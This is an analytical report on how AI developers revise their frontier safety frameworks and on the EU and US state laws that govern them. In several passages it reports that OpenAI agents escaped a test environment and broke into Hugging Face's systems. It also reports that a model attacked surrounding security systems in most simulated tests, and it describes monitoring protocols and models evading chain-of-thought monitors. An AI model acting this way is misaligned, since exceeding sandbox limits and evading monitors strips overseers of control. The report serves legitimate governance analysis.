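| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | No change; rewrote the threshold for novel weapons |
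| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | No change |

Six of the twelve revisions changed the list of risk domains. Anthropic changed its list only in versions 2.0 and 3.0, but Google DeepMind reorganised its treatment of misalignment in an update numbered as minor. Version numbers are even less reliable for identifying changes within a domain. For example, Anthropic's version 3.3, also numbered as a minor update, changed which models would cross the novel weapons threshold.

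The companies also revise their policies at very different rates. Google DeepMind has published a new version every seven to nine months. Anthropic issued five between February and July 2026. OpenAI made its first changes after 16 months. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported those changes, and OpenAI has not published another version since.

### What the change logs leave out

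When OpenAI removed or downgraded risk domains in April 2025, it listed the changes to persuasion and nuclear weapons in its change log and gave reasons for both elsewhere in the framework. Its main omission concerned testing, which determines how much protection listing a domain provides.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that OpenAI had reduced its commitment to test fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose) without mentioning this in its change log. Fine-tuning can strengthen a dangerous skill or weaken a model's refusals, so testing only the original model may miss the danger.

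The text of the OpenAI framework supports Adler's point about the log. None of the log's twelve entries mentions fine-tuning. The closest one lists "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities, which sounds like an improvement. In that section, OpenAI says evaluators would fine-tune a model if, for example, the company planned to release the weights. A footnote adds that fine-tuned versions of a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

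Part of the duty remains, because OpenAI may have to assess an existing model again if it lets customers fine-tune it. But the change log does not mention any change about fine-tuning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi warns readers not to rely on the log because it is incomplete.

A change log can also disclose a change but describe it misleadingly. OpenAI said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. But as Fortune (2025) noted, OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk. Perhaps OpenAI meant that it had never had to withhold a model under this rule, but the log entry doesn't mention the rule.

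Anthropic publishes "redlines", marked-up copies that show every changed word, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two that changed its domains. Its entry for version 3.0 also leaves out the removed domains. Anthropic could have listed them in a sentence, even if a redline of a complete rewrite might be almost unreadable. When Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, it promised to publish its reasons for changing its approach. Its general explanation of version 3.0 is a weak way to keep that promise for the domains it dropped.

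Anthropic has been more forthcoming about its lapses. When it published version 2.0, it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It also announced that it was extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work, so critics didn't have to compare two documents to find the change.

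Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. According to the GovAI commentary, it was the only version the company released without a press release. The company added a note to its September 2025 announcement, but few people would have reread a seven-month-old post. The framework lists the changes made in version 3.1, whereas its entries for earlier versions give only dates.

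That log omits at least one change. Google DeepMind records that it merged misalignment with machine learning research, but not that it dropped the higher of its two instrumental reasoning levels. The loss is minor because both levels were only illustrations. Still, the higher level described a more dangerous model, and the company has not said whether the research thresholds are meant to replace it.

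### OpenAI's unfinished revision

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical capability level. One reason for an update was that OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards a Critical model would need, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. OpenAI only expected to make this update, but it firmly committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

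When OpenAI published its separate compliance framework a year later, in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

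Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list of domains from the start, but the problem was where the safeguards applied. The safeguards against misaligned behaviour that come with a High cyber rating apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and a test arguably doesn't count as deployment. In a later post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

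OpenAI also said, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. No outsider has publicly confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI already had adequate protections but had not applied them to its own research.

#### The Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

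Both accounts describe senior staff with responsibility for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the result still counts as a team. The original article says that no single team now sees all the risks together, but Jain presumably does, since all three leaders report to her. The article also says OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it goes public.

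The reorganisation didn't change the formal procedure for revising the framework, because that runs through the Safety Advisory Group, but it could affect which changes people propose. The three subjects the spokesperson named are OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. Staff who are each responsible for an existing domain may be less likely to argue for a new one, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly who is responsible for sandbagging or autonomous replication. This is speculation, and a head of safety with a broad remit could easily offset this effect.

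#### From the August announcement to the Critical rating

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It presented its response as an application of the existing framework and compared it with the steps it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology.

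Eleven days later, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and deployment. Journalists called this a rewrite, but OpenAI did not use that word, set a date, or mention adding or removing domains.

In the same post, OpenAI described rules that it had already adopted:

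- Automated monitors must cover all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they must cover every use with tools.
- The monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they detect a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.
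- The strictest security requirements cover all cyber-related work as well as Astra.

These rules are more specific than most of the 2025 framework. They also apply during training and testing, where the Hugging Face breach had exposed a gap.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its April 2025 framework was still in force. OpenAI had expected, but had not promised, to update the framework first. The missing update mattered because it was supposed to establish what a Critical model requires.

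It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. OpenAI argues that it put new safety and security requirements in place before restarting the large run, and that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. On a generous reading, OpenAI was free to continue because it specified the Critical safeguards during August. A stricter reading is that it wrote the standard for one model while already developing it, and never added the standard to the framework.

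The generous reading is plausible because OpenAI didn't promise to specify the safeguards in any particular place. OpenAI also has some evidence that they work. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, that gives a model very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never tried. However, a model that recognised the test might behave better than it would elsewhere, and OpenAI itself decided how much evidence was enough.

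#### Has a new framework appeared?

OpenAI had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 list of three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories still applied. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the second model to receive a Critical rating under the framework. The framework does not define safeguards for that level.

OpenAI's 18 November post on managing frontier risk is the closest thing to a new framework. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it now uses safety cases and believes frontier models should train without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from their test environments. The post is organised around layers of protection and stages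 of development, not risk domains.

The post gives the Safety Advisory Group a less definite role in these reviews than the framework does. It says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, while under the framework the group's review of every covered model is a standard step. OpenAI may not have intended to weaken this role, and the framework still applies. But if the post is a preview of the framework's next version, it will be worth checking how that version describes the group's review.

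OpenAI had to respond to the breach within days, but it has good reason to take longer over revising its framework, since it might write a better one after learning which of the new controls work. Three months after the August announcement, though, its practice still went well beyond what its written policy required. When a rule exists only in a blog post, OpenAI can relax it without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group or an entry in a change log.

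At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would prioritise whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour.

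This proposal is addressed to other companies and does not revise OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI adopted it, a model's general ability could trigger safeguards even if nobody had identified a specific danger, which would help with unforeseen harms that a list of domains misses. But perplexity is a weak indicator of whether a model can make a weapon, so general thresholds would have to supplement rather than replace the existing domains.

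### Scheduled reviews, incidents and approaching thresholds

Scheduled reviews explain little of this history. Anthropic's version 2.0 comes closest to a routine revision, since the company used it to reflect on its first year under the policy. Google DeepMind revises regularly, but more often than its yearly review requires, and it has not said that any version resulted from that review. OpenAI's yearly review was due by April 2026, and no new version followed. The company may have reviewed its framework and decided against changes, although it had to look beyond that framework only four months later.

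Of the three companies' revisions, OpenAI's unfinished one is the most clearly connected to an incident, the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI also cited the preliminary results on Astra. The breach seems to have influenced the new rules more, since most of them deal with containing and monitoring models during research. On 7 August, when OpenAI had the Astra results and had known about the breach for weeks, it still presented the existing framework as a sufficient guide. The incident therefore changed OpenAI's practice quickly but has not yet changed its published policy.

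Several revisions came when models were approaching a threshold. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and it first treated a model as High three months later. In the same month that Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to a model, it issued version 2.2, which excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Version 3.0 came two weeks after Anthropic's admission about the entry-level research threshold, which fits the same pattern.

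A company has a legitimate reason to revise its policy when a model comes close to posing a danger, because by then the company knows much more about that danger. It may discover that a threshold is ambiguous or that a safeguard doesn't address the real threat. But this is also when a strict threshold starts to cost money, so outsiders can't easily tell from the timing alone whether a revision is a correction or an excuse. OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, removed some obligations but added detailed safeguards for the domains that remained.

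Developers could make these revisions easier to trust by judging any model already in testing under both the old and new thresholds and publishing both results. They could still correct a bad threshold, but the public could see whether the correction changed the outcome for the model that prompted it.

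## Which risk domains does the law require?

Developers choose which risk domains to include in their voluntary frameworks, but lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to address certain risks. The EU approach names four domains, while the three states define a catastrophe by its size and by what the model did to cause it. None of them specifies how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

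### The European Union's four risks

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers can show they meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the act.

Signatories must always assess CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process until it is. Even if one of the four is hard to measure or slow to cause harm, a signatory can't leave it out, although OpenAI's own criteria can exclude a risk on those grounds.

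Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The relevant measures, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), call for scenarios for every identified risk and for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. This partly answers the objection that frameworks ignore harms nobody has described in advance. Automated AI research isn't one of the four, so a signatory would have to identify it as an additional risk or treat it as a cause of loss of control.

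Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In its post on signing, Anthropic said that the safety frameworks the code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains the definition of "catastrophic risk" that the other two states later adopted. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

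- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft required more than 100 casualties, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

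The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A company therefore can't justify releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that another company's model already provides the same information. This avoids the "risk creep" that is a problem with some voluntary criteria.

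The main duties apply to developers that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and manage risks from their internal use of models. But California's law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these matters. It does not require a threshold for each of the three routes to catastrophe, or a pause when a model crosses a threshold.

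New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original law covered developers based on their spending on computing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment also replaced the law's definition of harm with the one in SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding than SB 53 about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

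Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but developers don't need a framework under it until January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together create a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models throughout the country.

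The table compares what the EU code and the state laws cover.

| Risk domain | EU code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Always assessed | Covered if the model gives expert-level help |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Always assessed | Covered if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Always assessed | Covered only without meaningful human oversight |
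| Loss of control | Always assessed | Covered if the model evades its developer's or user's control |
| Harmful manipulation | Always assessed | Not covered, apart from some fraud and extortion by unsupervised models |
| Automated AI research | Not named | Not named |

The states' treatment of cyberattacks is surprisingly narrow. California's legislature named AI-enabled hacking as a source of catastrophic risk in SB 53's findings, but the bill's definition of that risk leaves out attacks in which hackers closely direct a model. Such attacks are a large part of what OpenAI's High threshold is meant to cover.

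The state laws also leave out political manipulation, even if it leads to violence. The "single incident" condition probably excludes scams that ruin many victims one at a time, though Meta's framework includes them. It would exclude most harm from emotional dependence too.

The absence of automated AI research is easier to understand, because such research causes no deaths by itself. A law that covers only capabilities with a direct route to mass casualties will tend to miss one that is dangerous because it speeds up the development of others. Anthropic's proposal for regulation, however, includes automated research.

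### An attack that kills 200 people

Suppose an AI model plays a part in an attack that kills 200 people and causes $5 billion in property damage. The attack exceeds California's limits for both deaths and damage, though exceeding one would be enough. It falls well short of OpenAI's voluntary definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Whether the attack fits California's definition also depends on what the model did.

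| What happened | Fits California's definition? | EU risk it falls under |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a group expert-level help in making a chemical weapon | Yes | CBRN |
| The model attacked a power grid with no meaningful human oversight | Yes | Cyber offence |
| Criminals used the model to attack the grid and approved each step | No | Cyber offence |
| The model wrote propaganda that set off riots | No | Harmful manipulation |

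The two attacks on the grid could do the same damage, but they differ in how closely people supervised the model. California's law does not define "meaningful" supervision. A criminal who approves every command is clearly supervising the model, while one who gives it a goal and returns the next day probably isn't. More attacks may therefore fall under the law's definition as models need less direction.

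If the attack did fit, the developer would have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours. An incident that harms nobody is much less likely to be reportable. For example, no one appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the breach would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk and have occurred outside a test designed to elicit deception.

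The difference in scale between the two definitions of harm matters more when OpenAI decides whether to track a domain than when it assesses an individual model. Its High threshold in biology and chemistry covers help with known threats, even if the most likely attack would kill 200 people. Using California's figures would make it easier to justify a formal domain for radiological weapons, since a dirty bomb could plausibly injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion to clean up. The figures would do less to justify a domain for manipulation, because it would still be hard to trace a death back to a conversation.

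### The compliance frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate frameworks to comply with these laws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for SB 53, on 19 December 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control.

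By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) also included harmful manipulation in its description of the framework. Anthropic had little reason to add it because of California's law, so the EU code is the more likely explanation.

OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The table compares both companies' compliance frameworks with their voluntary ones.

| Risk domain | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance |
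|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Thresholds | Included | Tracked Category | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | No threshold | Included | Research Category | Named, but no tiers |
| Cyber | No threshold | Included | Tracked Category | Three tiers |
| Loss of control or sabotage | Threshold | Included | Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Included by July 2026 | Outside the framework | Named, but no tiers |
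| Automated AI research | Threshold | Not named as a category | Tracked Category | Under loss of control |

The risks in Anthropic's compliance framework differ considerably from those in its voluntary policy. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy. The voluntary policy has a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic doesn't name among its compliance categories. Anthropic says the compliance framework uses a tiered system to evaluate models in each category. It describes the voluntary policy as reflecting what it believes best practice should be, so it is odd that this policy leaves out more of the risks than the compliance framework does.

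OpenAI's compliance framework adds little to the company's Preparedness Framework on biology, chemistry and hacking, where the upper two tiers closely follow the existing High and Critical thresholds. Both the EU code and the state laws include nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI has written no tier specific to them. It repeats its reasons for not setting a threshold and promises further research.

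The loss of control tiers cover deception, which OpenAI's Tracked Categories do not. A model reaches the second tier if it roughly matches an expert's impact on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls all of this exploratory except the part about self-improvement.

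It also doesn't attach a fixed set of safeguards to each tier. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it promises not to deploy a model whose risk is unacceptable. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, reaching High triggers specific security and safeguard requirements.

Manipulation gets the weakest treatment. OpenAI includes a heading for it among the risk tiers but defines no tiers for it. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind has written a manipulation threshold, which it also calls exploratory. OpenAI's definition of manipulation covers influence operations and election interference, so one of its frameworks again includes much of the subject it removed in April 2025. OpenAI has still not set a level of persuasive ability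 that would delay a release.

### Does the law stop developers from dropping domains?

Anthropic said in December 2025 that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments couldn't be "abandoned quietly". Developers can still abandon them if they disclose the change. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and California sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

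That duty could still be useful because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment without change logs and reasons. OpenAI promises to publish change logs and reasons for material updates to its compliance framework.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and the cyber assessment from its voluntary policy. The law didn't prevent this, and Anthropic gave no specific reason. It had designated a separate document as its SB 53 compliance framework, so it probably didn't think the duty to justify changes applied to the voluntary policy.

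However, Anthropic's compliance framework continued to cover all of these risks. The law seems to have preserved some coverage that would otherwise have disappeared from Anthropic's published frameworks. It may also have made the removal easier, because Anthropic could shorten its voluntary policy knowing that another document covered the same risks. This is speculation, but it would help explain a change whose reasons Williams and Freund could only guess at.

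Manipulation provides the best evidence that law affects scope. OpenAI had decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but it still included harmful manipulation in a document explaining how it meets its legal duties. Anthropic has no manipulation threshold in its voluntary policy but covers the subject in its compliance framework. Neither company seems likely to have done this without the EU code. Google DeepMind's case is less clear. It added its manipulation threshold two months after the code came out but attributed the change to its own research.

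A legal list could also make it easier for developers to cover the listed risks and look no further. OpenAI's compliance framework uses the EU's four categories, and Anthropic's list now matches them, although signatories are supposed to look for other risks as well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which predates these documents, found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. METR (2025) based its example framework for a hypothetical developer mainly on the EU code, so companies that copy it may well begin with the same categories.

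A developer would find it harder to drop a domain from its compliance framework than from its voluntary one. A signatory that stopped assessing manipulation would violate the EU code. If a developer deleted cyberattacks from the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could argue that it no longer complied with the law. But a developer could keep a domain and say very little about it, as OpenAI has done with manipulation.

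### Do legal duties encourage narrower promises?

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A detailed promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

OpenAI's use of two documents fits this worry. OpenAI says that its two frameworks together describe its practices, but it designates only the compliance one as its framework under California law. If that designation holds, OpenAI can break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without facing the penalty for failing to follow its designated framework. The compliance document is also worded cautiously. For example, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable".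 Nathan Calvin similarly complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy.

SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a voluntary policy. A company that claimed in such a policy to run tests it had secretly abandoned could be breaking the law. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect a company that sincerely announced a plan and later changed its mind.

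The penalties probably don't explain much. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer subject to the framework duty, and far less for the leading developers. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might worry them more. Some developers had also made vague promises before California enacted SB 53. By then, xAI had already hedged its thresholds and OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

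The compliance frameworks don't support the simple form of the claim either, because they name more misuse risks than the voluntary ones. But their commitments on each risk are weaker. The laws give developers a reason to mention every required domain but much less reason to bind themselves in any of them. This would lead developers to list many risks and promise little about each, which fairly describes OpenAI's sections on manipulation and nuclear weapons.

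When compliance is poorly verified, developers have less reason to keep their promises and less reason to narrow them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law protects employees who report violations, but it exempts incident reports from public records requests. California will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

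There has also been little time for enforcement. New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws before 2027, and the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act before August 2026. Congress could override the state laws. Anthropic argues that Congress should do so only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal.

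Illinois may provide a better test of whether legal duties make developers more cautious. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would let auditors see unredacted documents and require them to report any material departure from the law's requirements, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The developer would then have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

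The independent audits begin in 2028. Precise promises will then be more valuable to the public and riskier for companies, because auditors will check them. If developers make their compliance frameworks vaguer during 2027, there will be much stronger evidence than there is now that legal duties encourage weaker promises.

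## Do competition and cost lead developers to promise less?

A developer pays for its safeguards, but much of the benefit goes to other people. If it delays a model to make it safer, less careful rivals may overtake it. It therefore has a reason to promise less than it would if every rival had to make the same promise. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, so the rewritten policy, version 3.0, is the best test of the argument.

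### How version 3.0 divides Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

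| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with RAND level 4 security |
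| High-stakes sabotage | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Security research, central logs, alignment assessments, better red-teaming and externally reviewed reports | RAND level 4 security, controls on insiders, and strong evidence that models lack dangerous goals |

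Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company paused development while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The two columns differ most on security. RAND's level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had committed to this standard for more capable models, but it now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

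Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause when it can't keep risks acceptable. It still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In this second situation, Anthropic would have to match those competitors' safety before going ahead.

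These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard. The chance that all four met it would be only about 41%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had.

In its later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

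### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic introduced two kinds of document to compensate for the weaker promises. One kind, the Risk Report, covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose any changes to the safeguards it described in the previous report. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

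A company could therefore publish a report saying that the risk is high and release the model anyway. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. This promise is useful because a company could otherwise easily avoid discussing the risks of its own models by saying that its rivals are just as dangerous.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. But the goals are not binding, and missing one does not delay a model.

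At least one goal seems to have worked as intended. In February, Anthropic set out to build an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been hard to hide.

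### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, helped METR develop the original idea in 2023. He says he hoped these policies would make companies work urgently on safeguards and give governments tested practices to turn into law, but never expected them to bring about a large voluntary pause.

In his view, the old policy worked well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. To block dangerous biology requests, for example, Anthropic had to build classifiers into its products, handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers to exempt, and get partners that served its models to apply the same rules. This work fell to people in different departments who had other priorities, and a public commitment from leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

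The next level was much harder to meet. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline didn't arrive. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced version 3.0, citing RAND's view that level 5, the highest of RAND's security standards, is "currently not possible".

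Karnofsky also argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop or slow its work while its rivals continued. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but worried that the pressure would grow.

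This is a strong argument against letting a company decide whether to trigger its own very expensive penalty, especially when the tests are ambiguous. Anthropic addressed the problem by reducing the penalty, but it could instead have let an independent body make the judgement. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Many people who understand these risks have social ties to Anthropic's staff, who are also potential donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. These conflicts of interest are a fair reason to introduce outside review gradually, but they also suggest that Anthropic's own staff would be poor judges.

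Reducing the penalty hasn't made the research threshold easy to apply either. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed, reasoning that progress might then continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That looks like the kind of comparison Anthropic had ruled insufficient in July. The July change made the threshold harder to reach, though its rationale is sensible and "nearly twice" might have fallen short without it.

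Karnofsky's last objection to a pause commitment is that a pause might not persuade anybody. A company can lose confidence that its models are safe long before it can prove they are dangerous. If Anthropic stopped during that period, he thinks, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He believes a pause could be right in some circumstances but doesn't think anyone can reliably specify them in advance.

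In its policy, Anthropic presents the difficulty as a collective action problem, where companies would be better off if they all took precautions but none wants to go first. Karnofsky disagrees on this point. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, an offer to be careful when everyone else is careful will achieve little, because at least one company doesn't want that bargain, and governments would have to impose the precautions.

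### Clauses about less careful rivals

Anthropic's earlier promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0 broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

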